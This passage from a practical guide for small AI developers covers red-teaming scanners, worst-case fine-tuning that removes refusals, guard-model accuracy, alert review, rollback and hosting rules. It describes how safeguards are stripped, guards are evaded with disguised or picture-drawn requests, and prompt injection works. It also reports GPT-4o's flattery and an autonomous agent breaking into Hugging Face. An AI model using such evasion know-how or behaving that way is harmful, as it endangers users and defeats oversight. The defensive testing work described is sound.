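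The paired comparison makes this quick to check. In the example above, the result depends on 32 prompts, and one person can read both models' answers to them in about an hour, preferably shuffled so that the reader doesn't know which model wrote which. Reading another 50 answers, drawn at random from the remaining prompts, would show whether the judge is missing harm in both models. For the company's own prompts, people should grade every answer that touches on safety, refunds or personal data.

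### Scanners and test frameworks

Most benchmark prompts ask for something harmful outright. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model misbehave, also covers the tricks people try when a plain request fails. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a free program that automates part of this. It sends a model batches of text called probes and checks the replies for leaked data, invented facts, abusive language, obedience to instructions hidden in a document, and many other faults. Some probes adapt to the model's replies.

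ElZemity and colleagues used garak to test their security models, and their method is easy to copy. They grouped the probes by the ten security risks on a list from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. Their prompt-injection score, for instance, combined four families of probes. They ran everything five times and averaged the results. Garak covered only seven of the ten risks at the time. It had no probes to test whether a model reveals its system prompt or whether a user can make it run up huge bills, and a small company may well care about both.

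Even the unmodified models in that study failed between 8 and 23 per cent of the tests in each category, so a failure rate means little unless the engineer also scans the original model. Scores from different versions of garak may not be comparable, and Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists three releases between May and September 2026. Rubinlake recommends garak as a baseline before release but warns that its scores alone don't justify shipping a product.

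PyRIT, from Microsoft, suits a team with more time. It supplies parts for an engineer to combine: sets of prompts, converters that disguise a request in another encoding, attack strategies that build up over several messages, and scorers for text and images. It is the better choice if the team is worried about long conversations that gradually go wrong. Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is better suited to the before-and-after comparison. The engineer gives it a set of prompts, a way of putting them to the model and a scoring method, and it logs every answer. Newer scanners keep appearing. *Augustus* (2026) offers more than 210 attacks, including attempts to extract data, and works with 28 model providers.

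For the furniture company, one framework and one scanner are enough. Running four scanners would mostly repeat the same published tricks and give the engineer four reports to sort through.

### What people find

Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 AI products since 2021. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) advises starting from the harm a product could do and working backwards to how it might happen. The same model is much riskier summarising patient records than helping with short stories. A list of attacks is a worse starting point because many of them will be irrelevant to the product.

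Developers can narrow the search further by considering what the model is able to do. A small model that can't read text in an unusual encoding doesn't need testing with encoded requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a smaller model may have only rudimentary knowledge of weapons and may not need testing for that risk. This would help most hobbyists, who couldn't do that testing themselves.

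Most successful attacks are simple, which also helps small teams. Academic researchers often use heavy computation to find strings of characters that get past a model's safeguards, but real attackers mostly write prompts by hand, and in Microsoft's experience these often work just as well. In one Microsoft test, an image-reading model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the testers wrote the same instructions on a picture.

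Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on harmful content than when an attacker forces the model to produce it. Their testers have held long conversations while playing people in distress, such as someone who has just lost a relative or someone who talks about self-harm. Judging the replies takes emotional intelligence, and no scanner can determine whether an answer would make a grieving customer feel worse.

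The furniture company could do a modest version in half a day with its three people and two or three shop employees. One person plays an angry customer who wants a refund that the rules don't allow. Another tries to get a neighbour's address. A third mentions, halfway through a question about a late bed, that they don't see the point of going on. The shop employees will know which real customers cause problems, so they are probably more useful here than a hired security expert. If the assistant serves customers in another language, someone who speaks it should take part. Microsoft found that when one model family was trained to refuse in English, the refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, but it says that less widely used languages need more study.

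Some of the worst problems are in the software around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a video application whose outdated component let an attacker reach the company's internal systems, an ordinary security fault unrelated to AI. They also warn that developers must assume a model that reads text from strangers could produce any output and reveal any private information in its input. For a furniture assistant, that text might be an order-form note containing hidden instructions. Testing for this is worthwhile, but it is safer to give the assistant access only to the current customer's orders.

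The team should test again after fixing the problems it finds, since a fix can introduce new ones. Microsoft repeated this cycle several times for its Phi-3 models. People who spend hours reading disturbing answers should be free to stop, which is harder to arrange when the red team has only three colleagues.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

None of these tests shows what the model could do once a downloader has removed its refusals. OpenAI tried to find this out about gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

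The company imagined an attacker who had technical experts, good training software, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. It trained the model further, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. It then trained the model on biology problems, which the model could use a web browser to solve, and on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

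This required more than computing power. OpenAI used the internal training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and some of the biology data came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. For one new test, scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then wrote questions about what would happen if a step went wrong. Twelve other scientists answered some of the questions to provide a human baseline. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests.

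The maliciously trained model became much better at biology, mostly because it stopped refusing and made better use of the browser. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3 and some 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model, with browsing. Training the model for hacking improved its skills little, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

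These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They don't establish a true maximum, because an attacker could have used more data or better tools, or put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training. OpenAI also didn't give rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. All the models in that comparison are now more than a year old.

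A small team can't reproduce this. It could rent the GPUs for a smaller version, but it would have nobody to write the laboratory questions or judge whether an answer would work.

### What the Safety Gap Toolkit makes cheaper

FAR.AI's free toolkit automates a much simpler version of the same idea. It strips a copy of the model's safeguards by established methods, then tests the model before and after. It estimates dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers:

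danger = (accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects) × (share of harmful requests fulfilled)

The safety gap is the increase in this figure when the safeguards are removed. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly, and fulfils 5 per cent of harmful requests with its safeguards and 95 per cent without them. Multiplying the rates gives 0.03 for the released version, which is all a developer would see by testing only that version. Without the safeguards the figure is 0.57, so the gap is 0.54.

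An ideal test would ask realistic questions about weapons and check the answers against those of experts, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* explains that no such test seems to exist and that publishing one could be dangerous. The toolkit instead multiplies a model's knowledge score by its willingness score. It measures knowledge with public multiple-choice questions, and willingness with 1,111 open questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, which come without answers. Multiplying the scores can exaggerate the danger from a weak model, because one that knows nothing and refuses nothing will still score about 0.25 when each question has four options.

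The toolkit can handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight powerful GPUs, and small models need far less. It can't remove safeguards from quantized models. It also includes harmless training data, so before choosing a model to build on, a developer can check how easily fine-tuning on such data accidentally removes its refusals.

Running the toolkit creates a model with no safeguards, which the team should delete afterwards and never upload. OpenAI kept its own maliciously trained models private. The furniture company has little reason to create such a model, since its training adds nothing about weapons. A university group about to publish a model trained on chemistry papers has a much better reason. Even for that group, the toolkit supplies no expert data, browsing or specialist tools, so a low score shows only that simple methods didn't reveal much.

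### When the original developer's tests still apply

Most small developers will have to rely on the original developer's safety findings, if it published any. When FAR.AI wrote its paper in 2025, Meta had said that it assessed its Llama models for chemical and biological risks but had not described its methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 had a short section on refusals, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. None of the three appeared to have tested a model with its safeguards removed. Many popular derivatives are still based on these model families.

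How useful existing tests remain after fine-tuning depends on what they measured. Refusal scores go out of date, but a worst-case test holds up much better because the testers had already removed the refusals. OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss, for example, already covers the case where the furniture company accidentally weakens the model's refusals.

That reasoning fails if the new training adds dangerous ability. Wallace and colleagues point out that this can happen as a by-product of harmless work in science or security. A model could exceed the abilities its original developer measured if a startup trains it on thousands of security reports, or runs weeks of extra training to make it a better programmer. Connecting the model to a browser or laboratory software could have the same effect if the original tests didn't include such tools. Merging two models produces a combination that neither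 developer tested.

The engineer can check cheaply for added knowledge by giving the original and the derivative the same public multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and pairing the results as before. If the derivative scores no higher, the original developer's findings probably still apply to what the model knows. If it scores clearly higher, the team should find an outside specialist before publishing the weights, or serve the model without publishing them. The check won't detect better planning or tool use, so a startup building an agent that writes and runs code also needs to test it on practical tasks.

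A startup that trains a model from scratch has no earlier tests to rely on. Today it can often argue, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, that a small model has too little knowledge to pose much risk. But Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk.

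## Monitoring and response after release

Once the furniture company releases its assistant, some customers will ask things that nobody on the team thought to test. The company will see those requests only if it serves the model itself.

A team of three can run a useful minimum of safeguards for a model it serves: a guard model that checks requests and answers, a log kept for a short time, a rate limit for each customer, an address for reports, and a saved earlier version to return to. Many developers already do some of this, though Gao and colleagues found that their monitoring was rarely systematic.

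### Checking requests and answers

Checking only the requests takes the least compute, but it misses harm that first appears in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about a pesticide's toxicity, whose answer turns after several paragraphs into instructions for making a poison. A user can also disguise a request so that the guard can't read it, and the answer may then be the only readable evidence.

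Most assistants show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a guard that checks only the finished answer may act too late. HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters, scores the answer at every token. It stops the answer if the probability of harm reaches 0.975 at one token, or 0.70 at two in a row. The first rule is for short harmful answers and the second is for answers that gradually drift into harm. A furniture assistant's answers are a few sentences long, so the company could hold each one back until a guard has checked it. The check takes between a tenth of a second and half a second with common guards.

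A guard model can score well on a benchmark even if its verdicts depend mostly on the request rather than the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of theirs on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one harmful, and it classified only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. Nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first word, so the request alone was usually enough to predict the label. They trained it further on 106,043 answers, including many that turned harmful partway through, and false alarms fell by 38 per cent. A small team can test any guard model with a few such pairs, each made of a dangerous question with a refusal and the same question with a real answer.

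### Which guard model to use

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is one of the few comparisons of guards by people who don't sell them. It tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and 23 systems on a similar set of requests with answers. The table shows six of the open models.

| Guard model | Parameters | Harmful requests caught | False alarms on requests | Harmful answers caught | False alarms on answers |
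|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba), strict mode | 8 billion | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 0.6 billion | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 8 billion | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 billion | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2 billion | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

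The smaller Qwen3Guard does nearly as well as the larger one and takes up little more than a gigabyte. But false-alarm rates are unlikely to be this low in practice. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline items, and even zero false alarms on 300 harmless requests is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 per cent. Disguised requests were much harder to catch. When the researchers drew requests as pictures made of keyboard characters, the median system detected 11.6 per cent of them.

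Guard models score lower in other tests. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four older ones on items from six public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful items, and a 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2 per cent.

Three newer guards came out in the second half of 2026, and most of the evidence about them comes from their own developers or from competitors. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral's 3-billion-parameter guard matches the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard on text. Both score 84.9 on F1, a measure that combines how much harm a guard catches with how often its flags are right. Reflection's *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares Shieldstral with the company's own guard, Iris, with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5 per cent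 of harmless items. Iris caught 78.6 per cent of harmful requests and 93.2 per cent of harmful answers, while the best of seven other open models caught 66.1 and 65.7 per cent. The third guard, HaloGuard 2.0, matches much larger guards, according to its developers. Each guard leads or ties for the lead on its own developer's tests, so a small team should be wary of these rankings.

The choice of guard model may depend on which languages it must cover. Iris is for English only, while HaloGuard 2.0 has a version trained on 17 languages. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, compares scores across more than ten languages. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in its loose mode, gpt-oss-safeguard 84.7 and Llama Guard 4 63.3. For Korean, they scored 90.6, 82.3 and 72.1, respectively.

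In strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as harmful, Qwen3Guard's average in that comparison fell to 78.9. But strict mode caught 94.9 per cent of the clear-cut requests in *BELLS-O*, while loose mode would have caught 82.3 per cent. The company should try both modes on a few hundred of its own conversations.

The guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard use fixed lists of harms, according to a table in *TRACE* (2026). With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, the company can write its own rule, such as "Does this answer tell a customer to leave out a wall bracket?" In Mistral's test of unfamiliar categories, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Shieldstral works better with detailed rules than terse ones. Ponak also warns that a guard may seem to follow a rule only because the rule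 matches what it learned in training, so the company should test cases where the two differ.

For the furniture company, Qwen3Guard looks like the best default. Even the larger version takes about a third of a second to check a request and its answer, so 10,000 exchanges a day would take under an hour of GPU time. The slower gpt-oss-safeguard, which explains its decisions, is better suited to rechecking the messages Qwen3Guard flags. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where explanations matter more than speed.

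### How many alerts three people can review

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. The guard catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. That produces 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones. At two minutes each, these alerts take over three and a half hours a day to review, or about 25 hours over a seven-day week.

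The share of alerts that are real is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the guard catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 8 per cent. A guard that caught every harmful request would raise it only to 9 per cent, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15. When harm is this rare, a team should choose a guard mainly for its low false-alarm rate, provided it catches enough.

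Computer security has had a problem with false alarms for decades. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 per cent were true attacks, and 49 per cent correctly matched activity with a legitimate business explanation.

The company has several ways to shorten the review. The figures below are hypothetical.

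| Arrangement | Harmful requests reaching the guard | Real alerts | False alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 | 100 | 3 h 38 min |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 7 | 20 | 54 min |
| Narrower service | 2 | about 2 | 32 | 1 h 8 min |
| Second guard rechecks alerts | 10 | 8 | 20 | 56 min |

With the higher threshold, the guard catches 70 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of harmless ones. Each day, the company avoids 80 false alarms but misses two more harmful requests. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold may therefore suit rude jokes, but not messages from customers who mention suicide. Iris gives separate scores for 14 kinds of harm, so a team can set a different threshold for each.

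Raising the threshold works better with some guards than with others. Ovalle and colleagues found that models which reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores close to 0 or 1, with few in between. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model they used as a guard, did almost as well as Iris on requests at the normal settings but caught only 46.6 per cent of the harmful ones under the 5 per cent limit. Even that limit would be far too loose for the furniture company, because reviewing a day's 500 false alarms would take nearly 17 hours. Real customers probably trigger fewer false alarms than a benchmark does, and Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set thresholds using a labelled sample of their own traffic.

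The narrower service answers only questions about products, orders and deliveries. A topic filter sends a fixed reply to 2,000 off-topic requests, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, and nobody reviews these 2,000. Few of the other 8,000 mention anything suspicious, so the guard wrongly flags only 0.4 per cent of them. Some customers with unusual but reasonable questions will get the fixed reply. Even so, this is probably the best option for the furniture company, because most harmful requests never reach the model. A general-purpose chatbot can't limit its topics this way.

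The second guard clears 80 of the 100 false alerts and wrongly clears one real alert. This benefit depends on the two guards making different mistakes. Ponak says a few organisations already run a fast guard and a reasoning guard at different stages.

Human review usually comes hours too late to protect the person in the conversation, so the software has to act by itself. It can block a harmful answer immediately. If a customer mentions suicide, it can show a helpline number and a way to reach a person. The team can use its review time to find customers who were wrongly blocked and accounts that keep trying to get harmful answers.

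### Logs, limits and reports

For each request, the log needs to include the time, a code in place of the customer's name, the model and guard versions, the guard's score, and what the software did. The team needs the full text only for flagged conversations, conversations that customers report, and a small random sample. It might remove names and addresses before storing the text, let only two people read it, and delete the sample after two weeks and the rest after 90 days. Customers should know all of this before they start typing.

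The random sample won't reveal much about rare harm. In the original example, the guard leaves 9,891 requests unflagged and one of them is harmful, so someone who reads 100 a day will find a missed harmful request about every three months. The sample is much better for finding common faults, such as wrong advice about refunds.

A limit of perhaps 30 messages an hour would hardly affect someone asking about a sofa, but it would slow down a program that tries thousands of wordings. The company could also pause an account after five blocked requests in a day until someone reviews it. A patient person with several accounts could still get around both measures.

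Customers will notice some problems that no guard looks for. For instance, the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update might not have triggered a filter for harmful content. A button under each answer can send the team the conversation ID and a comment, and an email address lets shops and researchers report problems. ROOST says in its project roadmap that it isn't making tools for end users, so the company has to build the button itself. One named person should read the reports every working day.

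### Returning to an earlier version

To restore last month's assistant, the company needs that month's adapter, system prompt, guard settings and software. It also needs its own copy of the base model, in case the original developer changes or removes the download. Adapters are small enough that the company can keep every version. Restoring an old version should take a few minutes, but the team should practise it once before an urgent need arises.

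Suppose a shop reports that the assistant told a customer to mix two cleaning products, which would produce toxic gas. The engineer first switches to the earlier version and asks it the same question. If it gives the same answer, the company replaces the assistant with a contact form. Someone then saves the relevant logs before the deletion rule erases them, searches for other customers who got similar advice, and warns them through the shops. Once the engineer has a fix, they add the question to the permanent test set, and the new version must pass it along with all the earlier tests.

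At night, a simple rule can switch the service to the contact form if, for example, the guard blocks 20 answers within an hour. The rule will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong, which is acceptable for a furniture shop but might not be for a service that people depend on.

### Coop and Osprey

ROOST offers two free programs for teams with more to review. Coop sends flagged items to the right reviewer with the surrounding context, then carries out and records the reviewer's decision. Osprey applies rules to users' behaviour and helps investigators find accounts that work together. A guard's scores can feed Coop's queues, and its yes-or-no verdicts can trigger rules in Osprey. The two programs don't yet work together, although ROOST's *Coop 1.0* says the organisation is connecting them.

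Coop is most useful to a startup whose users can upload or generate images. It connects to tools that detect child sexual abuse material and can send reports directly to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives them. Building that connection alone would be a lot of work for a three-person team.

Kyodo, a messaging platform, told ROOST that Coop had caught threats the platform previously missed. Another Coop user, with tens of millions of customers, estimated that hosting Coop itself had cut its spending on safety tools by about 95 per cent. ROOST selected both examples, and neither shows how many harmful items Coop's users still miss. In November 2026, ROOST launched independent research into how accurately tools detect child sexual abuse material.

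A shared list with columns for the alert, the decision and the reason would be enough for the furniture company's 34 alerts a day, and it would take an hour to set up instead of the several days either program would take. ROOST's written policies may be more useful to the company than the programs. Contributors share example policies that work with guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers a ready-made set of policies for services with teenage users.

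### After publishing the weights

If the company had published the same faulty assistant for download, it couldn't switch anyone back to an earlier version. It would have four weaker options, and the first works only if the company sets it up before release.

A gated download requires people to log in and accept terms, which gives the developer a list of people to warn when it finds a fault. But people can give false details, and anyone who has the files can pass them on. Casper and colleagues also describe keeping part of a model on the developer's server, so that nobody can run the model without that server. This slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

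A version notice describes the fault, lists the affected files and says where to find the corrected ones. Programs that always load the newest files will pick up the correction. Others will keep the old version because somebody chose it deliberately, or because they use a quantized copy that someone else made before the correction. If it is safe to publish a prompt that reveals the fault, the notice should include one so that people can check their own copies.

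The company learns about other people's copies of its model mainly through reports, which can come through the model page's discussion section or by email. These reports depend on someone recognising the model. A customer who follows dangerous advice from a shop's assistant almost certainly won't know which model produced it, though the shop's developer may.

The company can also withdraw the official copy itself, whatever the hosting platform decides. It should remove the faulty files but leave the page up with a warning, because people who already have copies need the explanation on that page.

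None of these measures shows how people use the model, because a downloaded model runs entirely on someone else's computer and doesn't need a connection to the developer. A download count records how many times the files were downloaded, and a gated form records who people said they were. The furniture company could add software that reports usage, but downloaders could remove it, and honest users could reasonably object to sharing their conversations with the company.

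Tracing methods don't fill this gap either, because they can show where a model came from but not what people have asked it. Some developers put a watermark into a model, a hidden pattern that identifies it later, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Comparing two models to see whether they are related takes fairly little compute, so the company could check a derivative it already suspects. Searching all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and merged models are still a problem for these methods.

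## What hosting platforms and the law require of small developers

A hosting platform can also withdraw a model without its developer's consent. Hugging Face can remove a file, block access to it, or close the uploader's account, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to websites' terms. For a hobbyist, these terms may matter more in practice than any law.

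### What Hugging Face prohibits

The policy bans all sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it also restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Neither clause mentions refusals. Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards doesn't necessarily mean it was designed for attacks. A base model with no safety training might also write malware, even though nobody designed it to.

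Before uploading a model, users must also take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. This duty, which may apply only to users in Australia, is the closest the policy comes to requiring safety work. A hobbyist could easily be unsure what counts as appropriate, as the image-model creators were about other platform rules. In practice, people can publish a model, and most do, without running a safety test or writing anything about its risks.

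Hugging Face checks uploaded models for malicious code. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the security company Protect AI runs the scans, and users can see the results before downloading. The scans protect the furniture company's computers from such code, but they don't show whether a model will give customers dangerous advice, such as mixing bleach with other cleaners.

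According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, but the report opens a public discussion. If the furniture company finds a copy of its assistant with the refusals stripped out, it can report the copy for free, but the uploader will see the complaint, and so will anyone browsing for a model like that.

### The October removal

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 a month later. People had to accept conditions before downloading it, and it refused 7.5 per cent of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests.

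Other uploaders were offering versions of a DeepSeek model for cyberattacks. One GLM-5.3 derivative was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators said it had produced working ransomware in their tests. That model appears to violate a ban on content designed to gain unauthorised access. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

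The policy in force on 21 October was dated April 2025, so the platform hadn't just tightened its rules. Perhaps people reported only the first model. Whatever the reason, an uploader could reasonably conclude that a duller name is enough to keep a model online. A security startup with an honest purpose has to worry that a careless product description will get its model removed. It should keep its own copy of the weights and state on the model card who the model is for.

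GitHub, where people share the programs that remove refusals, forbids material that directly supports unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm, if the material had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began. A program like Heretic would probably be allowed, since researchers use it too. This rule is easier to apply consistently than one about what a model was designed for, but it allows much more.

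### Whether takedowns achieve anything

People who want models removed mostly worry about scale. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that frontier capability is now available to anyone "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". A report carried by WYSU (2026), a public radio station, describes somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a named building. Nobody has shown that the model gave useful answers, or that the person couldn't have found the same material elsewhere. But a user like this might give up if the model were harder to get.

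Taking down derivatives with the refusals removed should make the most difference for large models, which also have the most dangerous skills. The usual objection, that anyone determined can remove the refusals at home, is strong for an 8-billion-parameter model, because the tools are free and a good home computer is enough. It is weaker for GLM-5.3, whose 320 billion parameters take up 640 gigabytes at two bytes each. An amateur would probably have to rent a machine with eight or more GPUs and know how to use it, so a ready-made derivative saves them a lot of work.

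*Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the Drexel study, found that the top 20 providers accounted for nearly 86 per cent of downloads of the modified models it tracked. A few moderators could review those 20 accounts in a week. Banned providers might return under new names, but they would lose their followers and every existing link to their files.

Re-uploading can undermine a platform's ban. The image-model site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users then organised on Discord to download the models and put them on Hugging Face, an even bigger platform. The Drexel study describes the alternatives to Hugging Face as far less widely adopted, so a ban by Hugging Face would push models towards smaller platforms, where fewer casual users would come across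 them.

Removing too many models from hosting platforms would hurt defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack material, and that this didn't work. Boudier works for Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion that defenders should host open models themselves. Still, if a platform deleted every model that will discuss malware, people responding to attacks would lose those models too.

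On balance, Hugging Face should enforce its existing rule and remove models whose makers advertise them for attacks. This would barely affect legitimate users. It would not address the thousands of models that simply don't refuse harmful requests, which the policy as written doesn't clearly cover.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion but doesn't own it yet. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to close the deal in the first half of 2027 and that regulators had yet to clear it. Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) says the US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

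In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. He also says that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation there, but the announcement gives no details and doesn't address models whose safeguards have been removed. Nvidia could afford far more moderators than Hugging Face can. But it also sells the hardware people use to run these models, and its promise to stay open to every builder would make an unpopular removal harder to defend.

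Hugging Face's terms give it a lot of power over small developers. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models, so a single change to those terms could affect more small developers than most laws do.

### Services that run models for users

Some people pay a service to run a model instead of downloading it, and send their requests over the internet. The Drexel study found just one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter, one of these services.

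Such a service looks like a much easier point of control than a download site. It has paying customers, it can see requests, and when it withdraws a model, everyone who used it there loses access. It could also put a guard model in front of every derivative it runs, so that small developers wouldn't each have to add their own.

The figure of one in 529 is weaker evidence than it looks, since it comes from one service and dates from 3 October 2025. The study doesn't explain the gap, which could reflect a rule, a commercial choice or a lack of demand. More than half of the modified models it identified came in a file format made for home computers, so many of their users didn't need a service. Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, so somebody was hosting those models outside the big catalogues.

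People can also rent bare GPUs and load whatever they like. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 160 gigabytes and fits on three or four large GPUs, at perhaps $10 an hour. The company renting out the machine normally doesn't look at what runs on it, and most of its customers would object if it did. Controls on model-running services would therefore stop casual users of the largest models, who don't own the hardware and lack the skill to set up a rented machine. These controls would barely affect small models or organised criminals.

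### Which laws reach a small developer

The laws differ mainly in what brings a developer under them.

| Law | Who it covers | The furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Whoever trains such a model, or changes one using over a third of its original training compute | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose a chatbot | Whoever provides a system that talks to people | Covered if it serves the EU |
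| EU product liability rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Whoever supplies software commercially | Covered if it sells in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Whoever trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large companies that train such models | Not covered |
| California's SB 243 | Whoever runs a companion chatbot | Not covered, because customer-service bots are exempt |

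The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

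According to the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the developer can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the threshold must document only the change and any new training data, unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case the stricter duties for such models also apply.

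### A fine-tune far below the EU threshold

A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Suppose the furniture company's 5,000 conversations average 600 tokens each. Three passes through them make 9 million tokens, so training all 8 billion parameters would take

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ operations

LoRA takes somewhat less compute. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported for Llama 3.1, the original run took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. The company's fine-tuning uses less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens, which would cost around half a million dollars in GPU time.

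Under the guideline, almost no fine-tuner counts as a provider, which was presumably the intention. But compute is a poor measure of what happens to safeguards. Someone can strip the refusals from a large model with little compute and stay far below the threshold. By this test, that person is no more a provider than the furniture company is, even though they deliberately removed the original developer's protections. The guidelines describe the one-third figure as indicative, so the Commission could in principle consider other factors.

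A startup that trains its own model can quite easily fall under the rules for general-purpose models. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 11 trillion tokens, about the scale of Hugging Face's SmolLM3, takes about 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the level at which the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose. If the startup publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, and doesn't charge for the model, it doesn't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training data. It would probably lose the exemption if its licence limited what people may use the model for, and no model with systemic risk qualifies.

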